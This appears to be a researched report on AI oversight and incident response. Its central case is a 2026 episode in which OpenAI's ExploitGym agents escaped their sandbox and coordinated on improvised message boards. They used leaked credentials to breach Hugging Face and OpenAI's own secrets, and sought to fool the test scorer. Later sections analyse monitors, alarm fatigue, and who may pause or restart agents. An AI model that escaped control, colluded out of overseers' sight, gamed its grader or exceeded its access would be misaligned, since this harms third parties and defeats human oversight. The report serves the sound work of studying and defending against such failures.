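These faults lowered the quality of Claude's output, but neither post-mortem reports that Claude became more willing to do something dangerous. Poor code can still harm whoever runs it, and Fortune reports that cybersecurity professionals had warned about the code Claude Code was producing.

The same blind spot would be worse if a model became less safe, because programmers complain when their code stops working, often with an example, but someone who gets forbidden help with a break-in has every reason to keep quiet. If one group of servers had been running Claude with weaker refusals, sticky routing would also have tended to keep sending an attacker's requests to those servers.

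Changes to an agent's reasoning are a particular concern. Kaplan's altered model gave the safe answer far less often with its reasoning switched off, although he had deliberately trained it on harmful advice. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning could become dangerous without any change in its training. Suppose Lark is tidying a company's files and works out that one folder, despite its name, holds the only copy of the payroll records. If the program then discards that reasoning, Lark might delete the folder an hour later, a failure that a test of short jobs would never catch.

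### A hospital that switched its alerts off

The sepsis case is older and ended better. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the health-records company Epic supplies hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of it. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital filled with patients whose fevers had a different cause, and the model raised too many false alarms. The hospital's committee in charge of clinical AI took the model out of use that April.

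In the terms used for Lark, this was data drift, because the hospital had different patients, and concept drift, because the same fever was now a sign of something else. Nobody had altered the model, so there was no earlier version to restore, and the committee needed the authority to switch it off.

The alerts had not been very good before the pandemic either. A 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the university found that, in hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A drift monitor would not have revealed this, because it compares a system's performance with its earlier performance, which was already poor. A hospital therefore needs to test a model on its own patients before relying on it.

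Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Later research at Michigan found that the original version did much worse when it had only the information recorded before doctors began to suspect sepsis, because some of its apparent predictive ability had come from the doctors' own actions.

### Who noticed, and how soon

| Case | What changed | Measure that would have shown it | Time until a remedy | Who noticed first |
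|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in long conversations | Safeguards weakened as messages accumulated | Late replies compared with early ones | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude, 2025 | Routing and choice of tokens | The same prompts sent to every group of servers | 30 days for the first fault | Users |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Reasoning effort, retained reasoning and instructions | Long jobs in the public version, with breaks | 34, 15 and 4 days | Users |
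| Sepsis alerts, 2020 | The patients | Share of patients flagged, and how many had sepsis | Weeks | The hospital |

In each of the chatbot cases, standard tests could easily miss the change because it affected only some servers, or only long or interrupted sessions. Running more of the same tests would have helped little. The developers needed to break down the results by server, position in the conversation and product version.

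Complaints alerted Anthropic to problems because many of its customers were programmers who paid for the tool and could tell when it had got worse. A teenager in crisis is unlikely to report that a chatbot has become too agreeable.

The hospital acted faster mainly because its staff saw both the alerts and the patients, and a committee could stop the model without first finding a fault in it. Anthropic spent much of its time looking for causes. It could have restored earlier settings while it looked, but because several changes overlapped, it might not have known which ones to restore.

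Anthropic's faults are well known because it chose to publish them. No provider confirmed any of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected, so other companies may look steadier than Anthropic only because they disclose less.

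## Why did weeks of warnings not prevent the Hugging Face intrusion?

Anthropic learned from its users that Claude had changed. OpenAI had a better chance to act in the summer of 2026, because its own staff saw its agents misbehave at least three times before those agents broke into Hugging Face. Each time, the work continued or soon resumed.

Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a given software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the benchmark in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and used only for internal research. The rest ran on GPT-5.6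 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### From May 26 to July 20

Nearly everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw and decided comes from the technical report the company published on August 26, 2026. According to the report, the trouble began in training runs that spring, when agents sometimes received tasks that required a file they couldn't access. On May 12, one agent left a note in the service that supplied agents with software packages, asking whether any other agent had the file. Others found such notes and added their own, and agents began using the service as a message board.

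By May 26, agents had found a way through the same service to the public internet. That day, agents in unrelated work used login tokens that people had accidentally exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but its agents were already using other people's credentials on Hugging Face six weeks before it. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom the team told.

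On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. This diagnosis was largely right, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and the agents kept their access for eight more days.

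Their traffic then overloaded the service, which failed late on July 4. Responders investigating on July 5 found accounts and programs the agents had set up, and realised the agents had taken over the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

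Within a day or so, agents had reached the internet again, and by the evening of July 8 they had new message boards. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

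Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its role only because agents also attacked OpenAI. On July 19, its security tool flagged activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation and had found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

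| Signal | Who at OpenAI saw it | Who apparently did not | A step that was open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The leaders of incident response | Pause the training runs and read what the agents were sharing |
| June 27: network alert | Responders and on-call staff | The same leaders, who were still unaware of the board in July | Stop one evaluation and search the package service for intruders |
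| July 5: agents in control of the package service | Responders, who opened a security incident | The leaders knew of an incident but not of the board | Keep the evaluations off, or restart with a few closely watched agents |
| July 8 to 13: new boards and the attack | Nobody, by OpenAI's account | Security staff and the researchers running the evaluation | Read the agents' reasoning while they worked |
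| July 16: Hugging Face's announcement | The staff who contacted Hugging Face | Anyone who connected it with the events of July 5 | Search the logs of recent cyber evaluations |

The restart on July 7 is the hardest decision to defend. OpenAI had closed the routes that agents had used, much as Lark's developer might block the exact phrasing in a red-team report. The rebuilt package service no longer held the agents' old messages, but the research model had trained while the first board and the internet access existed, and it may have learned to look for both. OpenAI then launched at least tens of thousands of agents at once, and some ran for days. It could have tested the repair by running a few hundred agents and having someone read their reasoning. That trial might have missed the coordination, which grew with the number of agents, but it would probably have caught some of them looking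 for a way out.

### What the model had learned in training

After the attack, OpenAI used automated tools to review the written reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It found that during one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their computing environment. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach the original and copied it. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

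Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common throughout that run, but the serious ones, in which agents shared data they should not have, rose sharply. OpenAI counted these messages after the run, but counting them during it would have provided one more warning.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the behaviour. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, in OpenAI's tests. Yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

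$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than it allows for customers, and agents that could work longer were more likely to join the board.

The benchmark's creators had already estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks might be impossible. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 22 percent, since a model can't solve an impossible task. One possible reason is that a model could get credit for obtaining the right flag by a forbidden method. If so, models had cheated on some of the tasks OpenAI counted as solved.

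OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks before July, but then it would have lost the tasks on which a more capable model's improvement would first appear. It would have lost less by letting agents report a task as impossible and giving them credit when they were right.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. Between July 8 and July 13 these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.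 Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

The investigation also changed the accepted account of the motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online. Within hours of meeting on the board, agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They wanted to fool the scorer in case it checked how they had obtained the flags and failed them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer never made that check, and the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags. If the investigators are right about the motive, keeping the answers off the internet would not have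 removed the agents' reason to attack.

The investigators had unusually good access to the agents. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning and spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

The investigators had much less access to the company's decisions. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The agreed scope excluded the events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the adequacy of its safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI chose which data to share and could remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. They also admit that, while drafting,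 they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

The three investigators had too much material to read, so they inspected only a small number of excerpts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the rest. That model had taken part in the attack, and they caught it making errors and describing agents' misconduct too charitably. The main counts are probably sound, because the investigators could check them against the message board, but the account of why agents joined is less certain.

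No outsider has confirmed who at OpenAI knew what in May and June. OpenAI's timeline deserves some trust because much of it is embarrassing to the company, but it may leave out worse details.

### Why did nobody stop the evaluations?

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is partly fair, since nobody had a procedure for agents that leave each other notes, and a note asking for a missing file hardly looks like an attack. But forbidden internet access and a stolen administrator account are ordinary security incidents, and the responders on June 27 had accurately described what was happening.

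The lack of a category explains the repair better than it explains the missed signals. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says that it first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue". If OpenAI saw the events of early July in the same way, it would naturally have responded by fixing the flaw that the intruder had used. That works when the intruder is outside the company, but this intruder was OpenAI's own model, and OpenAI restarted it after fixing the flaw.

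The warnings may have failed to prevent the intrusion as much because the behavior looked familiar as because it was new. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack, so an alert that they were probing the network could look like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI also describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem that it fights constantly. People who often see agents cheat can easily treat the next case as routine, as NASA's engineers did with damaged seals. This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI has not published what the on-call staff wrote on June 27.

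There is better evidence that responsibility was split. Responders knew about the message board on June 27, yet OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 its existence was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. Information can fail to reach leaders without anyone hiding it, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. The researchers who trained the model could have told the responders what it had been learning, and the responders could have told the researchers about the board. OpenAI's promise to specify which teams must respond to misaligned agents, and who may stop the work, suggests that neither was clear in July.

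There is less evidence of pressure to keep the evaluations running. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service, which fits that description, but no published message shows anyone citing a deadline. The evaluations also had a safety purpose, because OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Still, OpenAI never meant to release the research model, so a pause would not have delayed a launch of that model.

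Hindsight makes all these signals look clearer than they were at the time. That is a reasonable defence for late May, when one team saw something strange, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other strange things staff saw that week. The defence is weaker for June 27, when responders had identified both the evaluation and the way agents were misusing the package service. By July 5 it is very weak, because the warning existed in dated records, OpenAI had the authority to keep the evaluations off, and it could feasibly have done so for another week. Those facts meet all three tests for a process failure, regardless of what happened afterwards.

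OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, says that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission that staff ought to have acted.

### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI defends itself largely by distinguishing its research from its public products. It had removed safeguards on purpose, as a test of maximum capability requires, and no customer data were affected. In early experiments after the attack, adding the instructions and software that surround its public products cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

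This addresses the fear that an ordinary ChatGPT user could set off the same attack. It is less reassuring about OpenAI's handling of research, because it shows that the company already had tools that could have caught the agents. OpenAI had used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads a model's reasoning and actions, mostly on its employees' coding agents. Runs with the filters switched off therefore had less of this monitoring, although they needed it more. One agent reacted to its discovery with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which even a simple monitor could have noticed.

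*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security consultancy IANS, stresses this gap in monitoring. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. It notes that the company's report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and the messages the agents left one another.

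OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection after learning what to look for, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different kind of misconduct. An alert also has to lead to a decision, and the run continued after the security team received one two weeks before the attack.

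The company further describes the incident as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had reason to know about each of these. The benchmark's creators had warned about the tasks, OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and staff had seen the messages. Rarity is also less reassuring at this scale. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a message board. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

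$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

and the others only have to find it.

*More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, a commentary published in July before the details were known, called the episode "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" because the agents had operated for days without human monitoring. It gave OpenAI some credit for disclosing its role quickly, but said the company could hardly have kept it quiet. The August report supports the criticism of procedure. On supervision, it adds that people had looked at the agents' behaviour and let it continue.

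California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before it. On the published record, staff did both. They missed the importance of the board, and they knew about the forbidden internet access but did not act on it for weeks.

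According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, only 27 of which (about a third) it had made public. The figure of 80 counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested it.

### Other companies, and September 20

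OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that California had singled the company out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is at least partly right, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both said within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

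Anthropic's case involved three organisations and evaluations it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the case on July 30, after the Hugging Face attack had become public. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. These cases make it less likely that something peculiar to OpenAI's models caused the behaviour. They don't excuse the restart on July 7, because OpenAI had already seen the behaviour in its own systems.

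In a later incident, on September 20, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI's August plan had called for staff to pause such activity within 30 minutes unless they could show the alert was false.

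If the complaint is right, detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover its own role, but the ability to stop the agent had improved less. Two hours is also a long time, given that agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI was much more cautious in September than it had been in July. By September 25 it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India story links the pause to the September 20 incident, while an Associated Press story from the same week, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After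 Agents Probed Government Sites*, links it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both may have contributed. One agent contacting a chatbot did far less damage than the agents OpenAI restarted on July 7, but this time the company stopped more than the run where it had found the problem.

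## Who should be alerted, how fast, and with what power to stop?

OpenAI's responders had an accurate alert on June 27 and let the run continue. A company that monitors every agent also has to find the few accurate alerts among many false ones. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches 95 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Nearly all of its roughly 1,010 daily alerts would be false, as with the monitor on Lark's conversations. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 505 staff-hours a day, or 63 eight-hour shifts.

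This monitor is good by most standards. But for even half of its alerts to be real, it would have to cut its false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 harmless runs.

### What a second check changes

A cheaper solution is to put a slower, more careful check behind the first. Say a second program reads each flagged run in full, clears 98 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the real ones:

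| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 1,010 | 29 |
| Share that are real | 1 percent | 30 percent |
| Review time a day | 505 hours | 14 hours |
| Dangerous runs missed a day | 0.5 | About 1.5 |

The workload falls by 97 percent, but the company misses nearly three times as many dangerous runs. The second check can't recover anything the first one missed, and it may be too lenient. The AI model that Wijk and colleagues used to analyse the Hugging Face attack sometimes described the agents' misconduct too charitably, and an automated investigator could make the same mistake. Both checks can also miss a danger that is spread over many runs, such as agents exchanging notes that each look harmless. IANS therefore advises companies to compare agents' behaviour across runs.

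OpenAI described a system of this kind on August 18, 2026. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the runs it covers.

### Alarm fatigue

With only the first check, each of the 63 reviewers reads 16 alerts a shift and sees a real one about once every seven shifts. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99 percent of the time. People in this position start to skim and assume the next alert is false, which is called alarm fatigue.

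Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn by trial and reward. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't attribute these dismissals to fatigue. Loose rules for dismissing flags may explain them equally well, since the company is now tightening those rules.

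Cutting reviewers can make a monitor ineffective even if it keeps running. Lark's twenty reviewers had about fifty alerts a day each, which left them under ten minutes per alert. The eight who remained after the cut had under four minutes. If those eight spent half an hour on each alert, they would review 128 a day and reach only about 1.2 of the ten dangerous runs. The company could still truthfully report that the monitor flags 95 percent of dangerous runs.

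Staff-hours also don't show how long alerts wait. Alerts arrive at random, including at night, so fourteen hours of work a day takes more than the two people that total suggests. With one reviewer always on duty, an alert would wait an average of 22 minutes before anyone opened it. With two on duty, the average wait would fall below two minutes, but each reviewer would be idle about 70 percent of the time, making them an obvious target for the next round of cuts.

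### From an alert to a decision

A reviewer who finds a real attack needs to know whom to call and what that person may do. For Lark, the rules might look like this:

| Level | Observable event | Who gets the alert | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries a blocked tool once and gives up | The run's owner, by message | Next working day | The run continues |
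| 2 | An agent scans the network or uses a login nobody gave it | The engineer and safety reviewer on call, by page | 30 minutes | The run pauses |
| 3 | An agent reaches the internet against the rules, gains administrator control or leaves messages for other agents | The heads of security and safety, by page | None, because the run stops automatically | All runs of that model with tools stay stopped |

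The events must be ones that can be identified from logs, because staff can disagree at length about whether an agent's behaviour is "serious". IANS recommends thresholds of this sort for unauthorised access, scanning and credential use, with the response fixed in advance. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had found agents using an improvised message board. That is a level 3 event in this table, so if the table had been in use, they wouldn't have had to judge whether to stop the run.

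Every role in the table also needs a named person and a deputy. The last column matters most at level 2, where the evidence is often unclear, because a default pause puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the results.

The company also needs drills. Lark's developer could plant a harmless run that imitates a level 2 event at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and time how long it takes to pause. Ten successful drills in a row would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the response works at least 74 percent of the time. Showing that it works at least 95 percent of the time would take 59 in a row. Planted runs also help with alarm fatigue, because reviewers see convincing cases more often, and they let the company measure how many of those cases reviewers miss. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags.

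### OpenAI's two half-hours

The plan that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026 contains most of these parts. When a monitor flags concerning activity, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

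On July 19, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, this rule would have paused them before they read the company's stored secrets at 14:43 UTC. The first alert came at 12:03, so the pause would have come by 13:03 even if staff had used both half-hours in full.

Parts of the plan were unfinished in August. The first half-hour is a goal, and it starts when the monitor flags the activity, which may be long after the agent began to misbehave. The pause depended on a person, because OpenAI was still building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered a page. It was also still defining its severity levels and clarifying who could make the important decisions. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams together, so without clear authority each could wait for another to act.

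Another limit is that monitors do not cover every run. OpenAI requires the new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August 7, it has also required this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Its accounts of its earlier monitoring differ slightly. On August 18 it wrote that it had concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, but eight days later it described a focus on internal coding rather than research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted that the escaped model was never monitored. A developer should be able to list the runs that no monitor covers, since staff will receive no alerts about them.

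OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim benefits from hindsight, and at least three things about it are untested.

First, the claim comes without a figure for how many false pages the monitor would have sent that week. Agents in a hacking test do suspicious things all day, and a monitor that paged staff about every one of them would also have caught the attack.

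It is also unclear which event would have triggered the page. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8, about three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. "More than a day" could mean that the page would have come at the first escape or up to two days later, when the agents had already organised themselves.

The last untested part is how staff would have responded to the page. A fair test would mix recordings of old attacks, including kinds the monitor's designers had never seen, with thousands of ordinary runs, and send the alerts to staff who didn't know which were which. The September 20 incident is the closest to a live trial, and by California's account the monitor worked but the half-hour rule failed.

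### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

OpenAI had already paused a model successfully that year. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access and monitored what happened.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. In one OpenAI test, a model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark's instructions, however, called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen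 it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI withdrew access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long jobs. It also built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

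This is a much better sequence than the one in early July, when OpenAI repaired a service and restarted its evaluations within two days. But the severity ratings look too lenient. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. If a company rates actions by their outcomes, it will treat near misses like these as minor. OpenAI's August plan lists attempts to get around a boundary as a reason to escalate, whether or not they succeed.

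The monitor could pause a session and alert the user, who could resume it if the alarm seemed false. This is sensible for minor concerns because the user knows the task best and can answer quickly. But she also wants the result, and after several false alarms she may press "continue" without reading the alert.

OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among other agents' files. The company had learned to monitor and pause a persistent model that its staff used, but it had not applied the same protection to its hacking tests.

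### Anthropic stops first and asks afterwards

Anthropic's changes of August 2026 depend less on a person responding quickly to an alert. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the task has already ended, the agent can't keep working if the reviewer takes an hour to respond.

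Anthropic needed faster monitoring. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Casar's office complained that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It now also tests models on a deliberately misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution.

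Anthropic also paused whole categories of work. It stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own cyber evaluations, and halted higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic asked outside evaluators to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed and the task can be solved, and to end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

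A classifier can block an action in advance only if it recognises the action within moments. A slower monitor can use more evidence, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build on its models, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor raises a concern. Even a notice that a block has been registered doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. A developer probably needs fast blocking for a few unmistakable events and slower review for everything else.

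### The right to stop, and what false stops cost

Many oil drilling and construction companies give every worker stop-work authority. Anyone who thinks a job is unsafe can halt it without permission or punishment, and work resumes only after someone has dealt with the concern. At an AI developer, the same rule would let a contractor who reviews alerts, or a researcher from another team, stop a run without first persuading its owner.

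But people who have the right to stop work don't always use it. Workers on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig had that right on April 20, 2010, when a pressure test of the well gave puzzling results. The crew accepted a harmless explanation and carried on, and an explosion that evening killed eleven people. A default pause helps in this situation because work stops without anyone having to be certain or brave enough to call a halt.

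Pauses have a cost, and most of them will turn out to be unnecessary. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of a needless pause, pausing is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)C$$

With only the first check from the start of this section, *p* is about 1 percent, so stopping a run is justified only if the harm is more than 105 times the cost of a needless pause. Adding the second check lowers that threshold to 2.3 times. A company without a good second check would stop about 1,000 harmless runs a day, and its managers would soon abandon the rule.

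The disruption from a false alarm also depends on how the company stops a run. A pause that saves the agent's work may lose half an hour, while ending the task can lose days. OpenAI's customers have no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so they can lose a lot of work to a false alarm. Staff who lose work repeatedly may also move it to a tool that nobody monitors. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-horizon model deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less. That is reasonable, but each adjustment should have a recorded reason and a new test, because a series of small relaxations can disable a monitor.

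A model may also learn to evade a monitor during training, so Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training so that it wouldn't reward evasion.

### Who may restart?

Many people should have the power to stop a run, because a mistaken stop usually wastes only some time and money. A mistaken restart can put a dangerous agent back to work just after everyone has relaxed, so fewer people should be able to approve restarts, and none of them should be responsible for the run's results or deadline.

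The evidence required for a restart should match the level of the alert. For a single run at level 2, a safety reviewer who has read the agent's actions could approve the restart. At level 3, the company should first explain why the agent misbehaved, then try the repair on a small number of closely watched agents. Anthropic followed a similar principle in April 2026, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and required every repaired one to pass a new review before returning to training.

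OpenAI has promised to clarify who approves a restart after an incident. If restarts followed the release rules in its *Preparedness Framework*, leaders who wanted the research to continue could overrule the safety staff, and a board committee would oversee their decision.

Giving the board committee the final decision on level 3 restarts would make that decision more independent, but also slower and less expert. The committee might be too cautious, because people would blame it for an incident and hardly notice the research it had delayed. It could set itself a deadline, such as three working days, with the model staying off until the committee decided. Directors can ask what caused the misbehaviour, who tested the repair, and whether anyone on the safety staff objected without needing to understand sandboxes.

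## Can law, auditors and whistleblowers correct a company's process?

A board committee with the final say on restarts would still be part of the company. People outside usually learn of a process failure only if the law requires the company to report it, an auditor gets access to the company, or an employee discloses it.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and secure the models and the machines they run on, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains. They must also attack their own models in tests and reduce the risks they find. A Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines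 for the reports: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Article 72 is the closest thing to a rule about drift. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people ask it about their health, so the rule probably wouldn't have covered the faults in Anthropic's Claude even if it had applied in 2025.

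In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom, and by when | Largest penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | EU AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
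| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | National authorities, within 15 days at most | Set by member states | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a public safety authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
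| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | New York's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

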